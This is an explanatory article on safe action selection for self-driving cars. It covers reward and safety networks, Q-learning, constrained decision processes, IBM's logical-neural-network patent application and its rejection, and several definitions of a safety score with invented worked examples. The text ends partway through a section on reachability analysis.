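# Scoring a self-driving car's actions with a reward network and a safety network

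## How a self-driving car chooses an action

A self-driving car's computers read the sensors, work out what is on the road, and operate the steering, throttle and brakes. The software must repeatedly choose between moves, such as keeping its lane or overtaking. One way to choose is to give every move two scores. A reward network estimates the move's future benefit (progress, comfort, time saved), and a safety network estimates how safe it is. The car then takes the move with the highest reward score among those whose safety score reaches a minimum, called the threshold. Both are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters that a training process sets from examples.

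Most of the terms for this design come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software improves by acting, receiving numerical rewards and adjusting its behaviour.

### From sensors to steering

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes the usual software layout as a chain of modules. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception identifies objects and lanes in the data, and prediction forecasts where other road users will go. Planning then determines what the car will do, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

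Planning has three levels. Path planning finds a route to the destination, behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre, such as "change left" or "stay in lane", and motion planning works out the exact trajectory for it. Behaviour planning comes after perception and prediction and before the steering commands. Some systems choose between complete trajectories instead, so they make the same decision at the motion level.

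For a car doing 40 km/h in a city, Kapse puts the limit from sensing to command at 90 milliseconds, in which time the car covers about one metre. Scoring the moves has to fit within that limit along with every other step. Errors in earlier steps also affect later ones. If perception misses a car in the left lane, both networks will score a lane change as though the lane were empty, and neither can detect the mistake.

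Some cars replace this chain with an end-to-end system, in which a single network maps sensor data directly to driving commands. This makes the system simpler but its mistakes harder to trace. Commercial designs can fall between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that predicts the behaviour of other road users, generates trajectories for the car, and supplies signals for validating them. Waymo (2026) also describes a separate AI-based safety system that monitors every trajectory the driving model proposes. Judging whether a proposed move is safe therefore remains a problem in both kinds of architecture.

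### State, action, reward and policy

Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow truck. Another car is closing in on the left, and there is also a car behind.

The state is what the system knows about the car and its surroundings at one moment. For a single vehicle, it often contains position, velocity and heading, according to *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026). The state must also include other traffic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes some lane-change systems that track the nearest six vehicles, some that track eight, and others that include everything within a set range. For the car behind the truck, a workable state would include its own speed, the gap to the truck, the truck's speed, and the distance and closing speed of the two other cars.

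An action is a move the system considers in a given state, and the moves available in that state are the candidate actions. Many of the lane-change systems that Li and colleagues reviewed use only three actions: change left, change right, and keep lane. These are easy to interpret, and an ordinary tracking controller can execute them, but having so few options limits how flexibly the car can move. Other systems output steering and acceleration directly, which gives finer control but makes both learning and stable execution harder. Choosing from a set of ready-made trajectories is a compromise between these two approaches.

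The reward is a number that the system receives after each step. Its designers write the formula for it, which defines what counts as good driving. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of such formulas into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. For example, the distance travelled in the last time step can represent progress, and a penalty on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) can represent comfort. Designers commonly combine the terms in a weighted sum, whereas the two-score design gives safety a separate score.

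A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state. Other policies give each action a probability.

The reward for a single step is a poor guide to what the car should do. Pulling out to overtake costs a little comfort now and pays for itself over the following half minute. What matters is the total of the rewards to come, and this total depends on how the car drives after the first move as well as on the move itself. The Q-value captures both. It is the expected total of future rewards after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy:

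Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and E is the average over possible outcomes, which vary because other drivers are unpredictable. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. A reward score is typically an estimate of a Q-value. If the designers replace rewards with costs, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the same definition gives an expected total of future costs.

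### Markov decision processes

Put these pieces together and the result is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choosing actions one after another under uncertainty. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, the discount factor, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the current state and action are known. Solving it means finding the policy π with the highest expected total:

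choose π to maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything from the past that affects the future. A state that included the position of the car on the left but not its speed would break this assumption, because a car in that position could be closing fast or dropping back. Real sensors never capture the complete state, because trucks, for example, block their view. Researchers handle this case with an extended model, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system receives only observations that depend on the hidden state.

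Nothing in this model sets safety apart. A collision is just a large negative reward, and enough progress can in principle outweigh it. The constrained Markov decision process adds a separate cost c and a limit d on it. In the form that *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses, the problem becomes:

choose π to maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

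The constraint rules out any policy that exceeds the limit, however high its reward. But the limit applies to an average, so a policy can still take a large risk on an occasional drive. Suppose d limits the average chance of a collision to 0.001 per drive. A policy with no risk on 99 drives and a 10 per cent risk on the hundredth averages exactly 0.001, so the constraint permits it.

A stricter version puts the limit on each action. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020), a study of lane changes on motorways, defines the safe set of a state as the actions whose cost in that state stays at or below a limit. It also adds up long-term costs over a fixed number of future steps, without discounting. This makes a limit such as "fewer than two lane changes in 10 seconds" much easier to state, because a discounted version would need a carefully tuned γ to cover the same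 10 seconds. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the count stops at the first collision, then the expected cost over 10 seconds is the probability of a collision in that time. One minus this probability is one of several things that a safety score can mean.

### How a network learns Q-values

Nobody hands the car a table of correct Q-values, and nobody knows the exact transition probabilities of traffic. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q-values from experience alone. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set out the procedure. The learner observes the state s, takes an action a, and observes the reward r and the next state s′. It then looks up its own estimates for s′ and takes the highest of them, the value of the best action available there. The reward plus the discounted value of that best action is a new, slightly better-informed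 estimate of what a was worth in s. Finally the learner moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the stored estimate toward the new one. Suppose the stored estimate for "keep lane" in some state is 0.40. The car keeps its lane and receives a reward of 0.05, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 0.60. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.59. With α = 0.1, the stored estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, from 0.40 to 0.419. Over many updates, a distant reward or crash comes to affect the estimates for the decisions that led to it.

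Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the correct values for the best possible policy. One condition of the proof is that the learner must keep trying every action in every state, without end. A real car cannot safely learn by repeatedly swerving in front of faster traffic, so developers train in simulators, which have to be faithful to real traffic, or on recordings. Kalweit and colleagues used both the traffic simulator SUMO and a data set containing 147 hours of overhead recordings of German motorways.

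The other condition is that the learner stores its estimates in a look-up table, with a separate entry for each state and action. Driving has far too many states for this. Describing six neighbouring vehicles by distance and speed, with each value rounded to one of ten levels, already gives a trillion states. A neural network therefore replaces the table. It takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Because similar states produce similar outputs, it can estimate Q-values for states it was not trained on.

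This way of training a network is called deep Q-learning. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the square of the bracketed term in the update formula, which is the difference between the old estimate and the new one. The new estimate comes from a second copy of the network that changes more slowly, so the target does not change sharply with every adjustment. A known weakness of the method is that Q-values tend to be too high. The formula takes the maximum of several estimates, and when these contain errors, the highest is more likely than not to be an overestimate. A variant called double deep Q-learning reduces this bias by using one network to select the action and another to evaluate it.

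The convergence proof does not apply to networks, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without the table. A trained network's reward score is therefore an estimate that is not guaranteed to be correct, and so is a safety score that a network learns the same way.

### Two scores behind the truck

Suppose the software in the car behind the truck considers four candidate actions, and the two networks return the scores below. The safety score here is the estimated chance of no collision in the next 10 seconds. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

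| Candidate action | Reward score | Safety score | Reaches 0.999? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change left now | 0.90 | 0.970 | no |
| Wait for a gap, then change | 0.75 | 0.9995 | yes |
| Stay behind the truck | 0.50 | 0.9999 | yes |
| Brake hard | 0.10 | 0.9950 | no |

Write R(s, a) for the reward score, S(s, a) for the safety score and τ for the threshold. The two-score rule is then:

chosen action = the a with the highest R(s, a) among those with S(s, a) ≥ τ

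Kalweit and colleagues call the same rule Safe Policy Extraction and state it in terms of costs. The car chooses the action with the highest Q-value in the safe set.

With a threshold of 0.999, waiting for a gap and staying behind the truck are the only two actions in the safe set. Waiting has the higher reward score (0.75 against 0.50), so the car waits and then changes lane. If the car had used only the reward score, it would have moved left immediately, with an estimated 3% chance of a collision. It would have stayed behind the truck for as long as the truck was there if it had used only the safety score.

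Once an action is in the safe set, its safety score no longer affects the choice. Waiting for a gap has an estimated collision risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the 1 in 10,000 risk of staying put, but both meet the safety threshold, so they are treated as equally safe. Hard braking, though it seems cautious, has an estimated risk of 1 in 200 because the car behind might not stop in time, so it is excluded from the safe set.

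Real scores would have to be much better than these. A car that overtook ten times a day, with a 1-in-2,000 risk of collision each time, would collide about once every 200 days on average.

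## IBM's design with a reward network and a safety network

On 10 November 2021 IBM applied for a US patent on a version of the two-score rule. Application 17/523,553, "Reinforcement learning with inductive logic programming", covers training the two networks and using them in a vehicle. Prosecution Insights' *Reinforcement Learning with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), a page on a website that tracks patent applications, reproduces a patent office decision that goes through IBM's 20 claims. Claims are numbered statements of what an applicant wants the exclusive right to. Claims 1 to 6 cover training, and claims 7 to 13 cover driving. The other seven restate the driving method as a system with a sensor, a processor and a memory.

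Inductive logic programming derives general logical rules from examples. Given many cases in which a lane change into a small gap ended in a crash, a program might derive the rule "if the gap on the left is small, do not change left".

### Training on extracted rules

Training starts with several Markov decision processes, each learned through reinforcement learning in its own environment. One environment might be a dry motorway, another a wet one, and a third a motorway in dense traffic.

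Software then extracts logic rules from these models. It picks out pairs of states and actions and expresses them as propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. "A fast car is close behind on the left" describes part of a state, and "change left" describes an action. A rule connects the two:

fast car close behind on the left → not change left

Finally, IBM trains the reward network and the safety network on the extracted rules. Each takes a state and an action as input and returns a score. The reward network is trained to maximise a reward value and the safety network to maximise a safety value, both while minimising logical contradictions. The claims give no formula. A simple version would maximise V − λC, where V is the reward or safety value, C measures how badly the rules conflict, and λ sets how heavily conflicts are penalised. Some conflict is likely when the rules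 come from different environments. For example, a 30-metre gap may be long enough for a lane change on a dry road but too short on a wet one, so two rules about the same gap would contradict each other.

IBM also claims combining the separate decision processes into one constrained Markov decision process. The reward network corresponds to its reward total and the safety network to its cost limit. A more common way to learn such a limit is a safety critic, which estimates future failure from experience without using rules. Engineers can read rules before the car drives, but rules are coarse, since "close behind" could mean two metres or twenty. IBM's networks reduce this problem by letting a statement be partly true.

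### Logical neural networks

IBM designed logical neural networks so that every neuron has a meaning that can be put into words, which neurons in an ordinary neural network seldom have. According to IBM's *Logical Neural Networks*, the network's structure matches a set of logical formulas one to one. Each neuron represents either a basic statement or an operation such as "and", "or", "not" or "implies", and the output of an operation's neuron has to follow that operation's truth function. An "and" neuron, for example, gives a high value only if all its inputs are high. Training can still change the weights, so that one condition in a rule counts for more than another. Riegel (2021), in *Neural=Symbolic*, contrasted this exact match with other hybrids, which either use logic to inform a neural network or extract logic from one.

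Truth values run from 0 to 1, and each neuron stores a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. Bounds of 1 and 1 mean that the statement is true, 0 and 0 that it is false, and 0 and 1 that nothing is known. The network starts with bounds for the facts it has and tightens the others in repeated passes. An upward pass works out the truth of a whole rule from its parts. A downward pass works out the truth of the parts from the rule. For example, if a rule holds and its condition is true, its conclusion must also be true. Because the bounds can only tighten, they cannot oscillate, and for rules built from simple propositions the passes always converge.

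Tightening can push a statement's lower bound above its upper bound, which is a contradiction. Suppose the sensors support "fast car close behind on the left" to a degree of at least 0.8. In a common form of real-valued logic, the rule above makes "not change left" at least 0.8 true, so "change left" can be at most 0.2 true. If the software then proposes to change left, it sets the lower bound of "change left" to 1. This exceeds the upper bound by 0.8, which is the size of the contradiction. If the left lane were empty, the upper bound would stay at 1 and there would be no contradiction.

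### Rejecting actions that contradict the rules

Neither IBM's claims nor the passages that the examiner quoted from its description report a driving experiment. The closest test is an earlier one by IBM researchers, who used contradictions to veto moves in a text game. Kimura, Chaudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge by using Logical Neural Networks*, called the method shielding. A reinforcement learner proposes an action, and the logical network treats that action as true and works out what follows. It then adds up the contradictions at all the nodes connected to the action:

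contradiction(a, s) = Σⱼ max(0, lowerⱼ − upperⱼ)

If the action fails the check, the learner offers its next candidate, which goes through the same check.

In the game, Coin-collector, the player must find a coin in a series of connected rooms described in words. One rule was to go east after finding a room there. Another was not to go east if that room held no coin, unless the player had already visited every connected room. Without this exception, a player at a dead end could not turn back. The player learned faster with shielding than it did using the same learning method without rules.

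Kimura and colleagues also tried a softer version called a guide. It scores each action as the midpoint of its truth bounds minus its contradiction, converts the scores into probabilities, and multiplies each probability by the action's Q-value. Learning was much faster with the guide than with the shield. They explained that the shield intervenes only when a proposed action breaks a rule, while the guide influences the choice of action at every step. They also warned that incorrect or vague rules could make the guide less effective.

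These results concern learning speed in a game where nothing was dangerous and the rules steered the player away from moves that would waste a turn. The experiment therefore shows that a logical network can veto a learner's choices, but not how many collisions such a veto would prevent.

IBM also applied for a patent on shielding. The application, published as 20220164668 under the title *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Logical Neural Network* (2022), uses the contradiction as a "safetyness" value and compares it with a threshold. It is inconsistent about which side of the threshold is safe. One formula and claim 3 treat an action as safe if the contradiction is below the threshold, while claim 1 treats it as safe if the contradiction is above. The paper by Kimura and colleagues has the same problem, since its method section describes high-contradiction actions as safe and its results section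 describes the shield as blocking them. Only the low-contradiction reading makes sense, because under the other one the player would make the moves that break the rules. A safety score on which higher means safer therefore has to reverse the sign of the contradiction.

The application also suggests finding the next candidate by setting the rejected action's Q-value to zero and taking the new maximum. Behind the truck, this would drop "change left now" from 0.90 to 0 and make waiting for a gap, at 0.75, the next proposal. This works there because all the reward scores are positive. If every other action had a negative score, as could happen when each carries an expected penalty, zero would be the highest score and the rejected action would be selected again. Deleting the rejected action from the list avoids this problem.

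Kimura and colleagues chose the form of their rules in advance and fitted them to prepared data, whereas the design in the later application extracts rules from what the learner found in each environment. Shielding uses contradiction to decide whether an action passes, but the later design uses it as a penalty during training and uses a score from a separate safety network to decide.

### Choosing an action on the road

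In the driving claims, a sensor on the vehicle supplies the state, and the software proposes the action with the highest reward score. It then compares that action's safety score with the threshold. If the safety score is too low, the software moves on to the action with the next highest reward score. The vehicle performs the first action that passes.

Behind the truck, the search starts with "change left now", which fails, and ends with waiting for a gap, which passes.

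Searching in order of reward always gives the same result as finding the whole safe set first, but it can be quicker. In this case the safety network had to score only two of the four actions, and hard braking was not one of them. The difference in speed would matter more for a planner that compares hundreds of trajectories within a tenth of a second. It disappears in the hardest situations, where most of the rewarding actions fail the safety check and the software has to go far down the list.

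The claims do not cover a state in which every action fails the safety check. The claimed design also applies this check after the reward network has learned its scores, so those scores may include reward from later moves that the check would block.

### The lowest score across scenarios

An action can be safe in one set of conditions and dangerous in another. Claim 11 deals with this by finding the lowest safety score across several scenarios and comparing that one with the threshold. Under claim 12, each scenario corresponds to a distinct environment used in training. For "change left now", the scores might be as follows:

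| Scenario | Safety score | Reaches 0.999? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.9995 | yes |
| Dense traffic | 0.990 | no |
| Wet road | 0.970 | no |
| Lowest of the three | 0.970 | no |

The car would pull out based on the dry-road score alone. It doesn't because of the minimum, which is the 0.970 used for the action so far.

A weighted average could give the opposite answer. If 98 per cent of driving took place on dry roads, 1 per cent in dense traffic and 1 per cent on wet roads, the average would be 0.98 × 0.9995 + 0.01 × 0.990 + 0.01 × 0.970 = 0.9991. This is above the threshold, even though the action carries a 3 per cent risk of collision on a wet road. The minimum does not depend on how common each scenario is.

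Taking the minimum over all scenarios makes sense if the car cannot determine which one it is in, for example because its sensors miss a film of water on the road. But if the sensors show that the road is dry and traffic is light, the car gains nothing by refusing a move because it would be dangerous in the rain. A designer could instead take the minimum over only the scenarios that the sensors have not ruled out, although IBM's claims do not include this.

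Adding environments can lower the minimum but never raise it. A design trained in fifty environments will therefore reject at least as many actions as the same design restricted to three of them, and poor training in one environment is enough to block a safe move everywhere. When the scores contain errors, the minimum also favours underestimates, just as the maximum in Q-learning favours overestimates. Both effects make the car more cautious, which is better than making it less cautious, but they could leave it stuck behind the truck. The minimum offers no protection in conditions that were absent from every training environment, such as ice, because no score reflects their danger.

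### The patent examination

The patent office first rejected the claims on 23 September 2025. IBM replied on 19 December without amending any of them, and persuaded the examiner to withdraw one objection, that the claims covered an abstract idea. But on 6 February 2026, according to Prosecution Insights, the examiner issued a final rejection of all 20 claims because of earlier work.

The main obstacle was an application from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with Smolyanskiy as the first-named inventor. In NVIDIA's design, one network learns from recordings of real traffic to predict how other road users will move. A policy network trains in this simulated traffic and proposes actions for the car, and a value network scores them. The examiner matched the policy network to IBM's reward network and the value network to its safety network, and concluded that the driving claims were not new. The examiner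 found the training claims obvious from NVIDIA's application combined with a paper by Schmidt and colleagues, who trained a driving agent and then extracted a decision tree from it.

IBM objected that NVIDIA's design produces no safety score. The examiner answered that the value network's scores relate to safety, and that IBM had not clearly defined "safety score". The claims require only that the network generates such a score from a state and an action. The examiner advised IBM to amend the claims.

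NVIDIA's value function combines rewards for reaching goals with penalties for collisions, whereas IBM's design scores safety separately. The examiner's complaint about the wording is still fair, because a "safety score" could be the probability of avoiding a collision, the distance to the nearest car or the number of broken rules, and a threshold of 0.999 would mean something different in each case.

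IBM also argued that a logical neural network is a particular kind of network. The examiner replied that the term has no standard meaning and that, under IBM's description, a logical neural network can be a form of recurrent network (one that feeds its outputs back in as inputs), which NVIDIA's design may also include. This answer is weaker against claims 6 and 13, which explicitly require neurons that represent logical operations and propositions. The passage cited against them mentions only a recurrent network. The examiner's case against the minimum over scenarios also looks weak, since the cited passage describes penalties for predicted collisions and contains no minimum.

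The examiner had a stronger case on rule extraction. The paper by Schmidt and colleagues describes turning the decision tree into logical clauses to prove properties of the agent's behaviour, although IBM argued that they disclose no logic rules.

After a final rejection, an applicant can still amend the claims, appeal or pay for another round of examination. IBM had three months to respond, extendable to six, so the last possible date was 6 August 2026. On 19 April 2026, Prosecution Insights still listed the final rejection as the current status.

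The application on shielding had already received a final rejection and returned for further examination. According to Prosecution Insights' *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Logical Neural Network* (2026), the examiner accepted that the method differed from earlier work but rejected it as an abstract idea, a series of steps a person could carry out with pencil and paper. The examiner also noted that the example of the rooms concerns useful and useless actions, and could not see how it applied to safe and unsafe ones. As of April 2026, IBM had no patent on either design.

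### Related designs from Qualcomm and Ford

Qualcomm does hold a patent on a related method, US 11,480,972, granted in October 2022. In it, Naghshvar, Sadek and Wiggers (2022), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, weigh reward against risk in a single formula:

chosen action = the a with the highest Q(s, a) − w × σ²(s, a)

Here σ² is the variance of the Q-value, which measures the uncertainty in the network's estimate, and w sets how much that uncertainty counts. The design can also drop an action whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. But a dangerous action can have low uncertainty. If the network has been trained on thousands of crashes after a certain move, the variance may be small, and then only a low Q-value can keep the car from choosing that move. The variance is more useful in unfamiliar situations, where the Q-value itself is unreliable.

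Ford's application 20200065665 is closer to IBM's design, and its score has a clearer meaning. *Vehicle Adaptive Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) adds a "safety agent", either a set of rules or a neural network, that estimates the probability of a safety violation during the planned move. Violations include collisions, near-collisions, and moves that force another road user to stop or change direction. If the probability is above 50 per cent, the safety agent replaces the move with a stop in the lane or a reversal of the manoeuvre, such as a return to the original lane. IBM's design would try the next most rewarding action instead. The 50 per cent limit, equivalent to a safety score threshold of 0.5, is also very loose. If the 3 per cent chance of a collision were the only danger in "change left now", Ford's safety agent would allow the move.

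## What the safety score measures

The patent examiner's complaint that IBM had not clearly defined "safety score" applies to the whole field. Researchers use this name, or one like it, for at least five quantities: a yes/no answer to whether the next step is safe, a probability of avoiding failure, an expected cost, the smallest margin in metres, and a probability calculated from logic rules. The choice of quantity can change which of the four actions behind the truck count as safe.

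To compare them, suppose the car and the truck are both travelling at 22 metres per second (about 80 km/h), 40 metres apart. The car behind is 25 metres back and travelling at the same speed. The car in the left lane is 30 metres back and travelling 10 metres per second faster. These figures are invented, like the scores.

### A yes/no check on the next step

The simplest safety score depends only on the state s′ that follows the action:

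S(s, a) = 1 if s′ satisfies every safety rule, and 0 otherwise

A typical rule uses time-to-collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The rule compares this time with a minimum. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum by adding a reaction time, the closing speed divided by the available braking, and an allowance for uncertainty. With a reaction time of 1 second, braking of 5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.5 seconds, a driver closing at 10 metres per second needs 1 + 10/5 + 0.5 = 3.5 seconds. The car on the left would arrive in 30/10 = 3 seconds, less than the minimum, so "change left now" scores 0.

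Hard braking gets a safety score of 1, although it is dangerous, because the check does not cover the next second or two, when the danger develops. A tenth of a second after braking starts, the car is only 0.8 metres per second slower than the car behind, which would take 31 seconds to reach it at that difference in speed.

A score that can only be 0 or 1 also makes the threshold pointless, because every threshold above 0 gives the same safe set. A small change in the car's path can flip the score. When Luo and colleagues took a collision and shifted the car's path sideways in small steps, a score based on time-to-collision fell from 1 to 0 between two paths 2 centimetres apart.

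They also tested how well various scores identify the collisions in DeepAccident, a collection of accident scenarios. Their main measure was the chance that a random collision case gets a higher risk score than a random collision-free one, so guessing gives 0.5. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for safe distances, reached only 0.529. A time-to-collision that projects both vehicles forward reached 0.685, and FutureRisk, their own mixture of physics and learning, reached 0.793. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed formulas, because cautious distances flag many situations that end without a collision, and because FutureRisk uses a record of how the four seconds unfolded, which a car choosing its next move doesn't have.

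### The probability of failure

A safety critic looks further ahead. It estimates the probability F that taking action a in state s, and then following a policy π, ends in failure at some later time. The safety score is the complement:

S(s, a) = 1 − F(s, a)

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) is an early description of the method for robots. It starts from a failure label I(s), which is 1 if the robot has fallen over or dropped what it was holding, and 0 otherwise. These states are easy to recognise, but the situations that lead to them are much harder to list in full, so the critic has to learn them from experience.

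A classifier trained on the label alone would only recognise a fall that had already happened. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pass the label backwards in time with a Bellman update, the kind of step-by-step update that Q-learning uses:

F(s, a) ← I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[ F(s′, a′) ]

If the robot has fallen, F is 1. If it has not, F is the discounted average of the estimate for the next state s′ and next action a′. With γ = 0.7, an action that always leads straight to a fall gets an estimate of 0.7, and an action that always leads to that one gets 0.49. The main difference from ordinary Q-learning is that a′ comes from the policy, whereas Q-learning assumes the best available action.

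The robot first pre-trains on an easier task where failure is acceptable, such as in a simulator, then learns a harder task with the critic already blocking risky actions. The policy proposes several actions, the filter removes those with F above a limit ε, and the robot picks among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. During pre-training, the robot picks actions just below the limit because these show most clearly where the boundary lies.

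The critic must be trained on many failures, so data from clumsy early policies is useful. But if a clumsy robot takes a careful step and then trips on the next one, the careful step gets a high failure estimate too. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect the critic's data with a policy that the critic filters. According to their appendix, however, they still draw the next action, a′, from the unfiltered policy in the update, because the untrained critic rejected almost all actions, including safe ones. The score therefore does not exactly describe the filtered policy that the robot follows.

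They prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε throughout the second phase, given four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exactly right.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε.
- The pre-training data cover every state and action that the robot meets later.
- Every safe state offers a safe action.

Srinivasan and colleagues say they make these assumptions for the proof, not for the experiments. The assumptions fit traffic badly. The second excludes small risks, such as a 1-in-2,000 chance of a collision, but most of the risks a car has to weigh are small. The formula for the fourth is also weaker than its wording. It requires only some chance of reaching another safe state, so an action with a 99 per cent chance of failure would satisfy it.

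The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way round. It fell into the lava 1 per cent of the time. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time, and about three times as often when trained with the same learning method without a critic. In the third, a robotic hand had to turn a cube. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method tested, but turned it better with the method that had no critic.

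The limit also controlled how much risk the agent took. With ε = 0.05 (a safety threshold of 0.95), the agent walked around the lava, while with ε = 0.2 it went straight between the pits.

These results show that a learned score can prevent many failures in new tasks. But the failure rates are still far too high for a car, since a 5 per cent chance of falling is a hundred times the risk of waiting for a gap.

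### What discounting does to a distant collision

When γ is below 1, F is not a true probability, because a failure that is certain to happen k steps from now contributes only γᵏ. Srinivasan and colleagues list default values of γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. With these values, the filter blocks an action that is certain to lead to failure in six steps, where the estimate is 0.118, but allows one that is certain to lead to failure in seven, where it is 0.082. This does no harm if the robot can still avoid a fall six steps ahead. A car travelling at 80 km/h often can't avoid a crash that late, because it covers 13 metres in six steps of 0.1 seconds.

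Suppose the collision that threatens "change left now", with its probability of 3 per cent, would come 4 seconds later, or 40 steps of a tenth of a second. The discount factor then decides whether the action is safe:

| Discount factor γ | Safety score | Reaches 0.999? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | no |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.9996 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.99999998 | yes |

Removing the discount causes the opposite problem. Staying behind the truck carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of collision every 10 seconds. Over 28 hours of such driving, the chance of no collision falls to 37 per cent. Over an unlimited future it falls to zero for every action, so the score could not distinguish between them.

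In the total reward, a crash is a single bad step among many, and discounting reduces its effect further. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for the separate collision estimate in *SAFER*, a system that plans by predicting the results of possible manoeuvres.

### Looking a fixed distance ahead

Another solution is to define the safety score over a fixed period, as the probability of no failure in the next H steps, like the 10-second scores behind the truck. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes such a critic. "Receding horizon" means that the period moves forward at each step, so the score always covers the next H steps.

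The safety network's training is more direct than the Bellman update. Software labels each moment in recorded runs 1 if no failure followed within H steps and 0 if one did, and the network learns to predict the label. Training still involves some discounting, because unsafe examples count for less the further away the failure is. With the paper's factor of 0.95 per step, an example 25 steps before a failure has about 28 per cent of the weight of one at the failure.

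Ju and colleagues tested the critic on a simulated robot dog, using stronger shoves than in training and unfamiliar uneven ground. On flat ground the critic predicted falls about 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for an earlier fall predictor called SafeFall. On uneven ground the figures were 25 and 17. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise, although their table of settings lists 5. With 50 steps the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered performance and sometimes the success rate.

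Researchers have built similar scores for driving. The critic in *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) predicts whether a collision will occur within the next k planning steps. *SARAD* (2026) uses a small language model that reads a state and an action, returns a collision probability between 0 and 1, and overrides the planned action if the probability is too high. Qu and colleagues' network estimates, for each tenth of a second up to 1.6 seconds, whether a collision will have happened by then.

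A 1.6-second horizon would be too short for the lane change. The car on the left needs 3 seconds to close the gap, so "change left now" could get a safety score close to 1. Qu and colleagues account for later consequences on the reward side, with an estimate of long-term value that doesn't score collisions separately.

### Expected cost over a fixed number of steps

A probability of collision treats everything short of a collision as equally good. An expected cost can include other things:

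S(s, a) = −E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{H−1} ]

Here c₀ is the cost of the first step, and the minus sign gives safer actions higher scores. Kalweit and colleagues use long-term costs of this kind.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 and every second spent less than one second behind or ahead of another vehicle carries a penalty of 1. "Change left now" has a 3 per cent chance of a collision and leads to an average of 2 seconds that close to another vehicle, so its expected penalty over 10 seconds is 0.03 × 100 + 2 = 5. Hard braking has a 0.5 per cent chance of a collision and leads to an average of 1.5 seconds that close, so its expected penalty is 0.005 × 100 + 1.5 = 2.

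The extra detail makes the score harder to interpret. For example, ten seconds of tailgating that is certain to happen and a 10 per cent chance of a crash both carry a penalty of 10, though few passengers would consider them equally bad.

If the limit applies to a running total, the state must also include the cost so far. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) gives the example of an agent that may spend five of ten steps in a rewarding but costly state. Without a record of how many it has used, it can only guess when to leave. Likewise, a car allowed one lane change in 10 seconds has to know whether it has just made one. SCPO's safety critic estimates the probability that the total stays within its limit for the whole run, rather than an average cost.

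### How the score depends on what the car does next

Every score that looks beyond the next step assumes something about how the car will drive afterwards. Take "Wait for a gap, then change", and suppose the waiting is 0.9999 safe. If the car later changes lanes into a good gap, and that change is 0.9996 safe, the total is 0.9999 × 0.9996 = 0.9995, the score used so far. If the car instead takes the first gap that appears, and that change is only 0.970 safe, the total falls to about 0.970, even though the car's current action, waiting, is the same.

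A score learned under one policy can therefore become wrong when the policy changes. If engineers retrain the reward network to favour quicker lane changes, waiting becomes more dangerous, but an unchanged safety network will still return 0.9995. Changing the threshold can also make the score wrong, because the filter is part of the policy.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, removes this dependence on the current policy by assuming the safest possible continuation. It begins with a margin m(s), which is positive in a safe state and negative in an unsafe one. For the car, this could be the gap to the nearest vehicle in its lane minus 10 metres. The score is the worst margin along the route:

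under the current policy: S^π(s, a) = minₜ m(sₜ)

under the safest continuation: S*(s, a) = max over all policies π of S^π(s, a)

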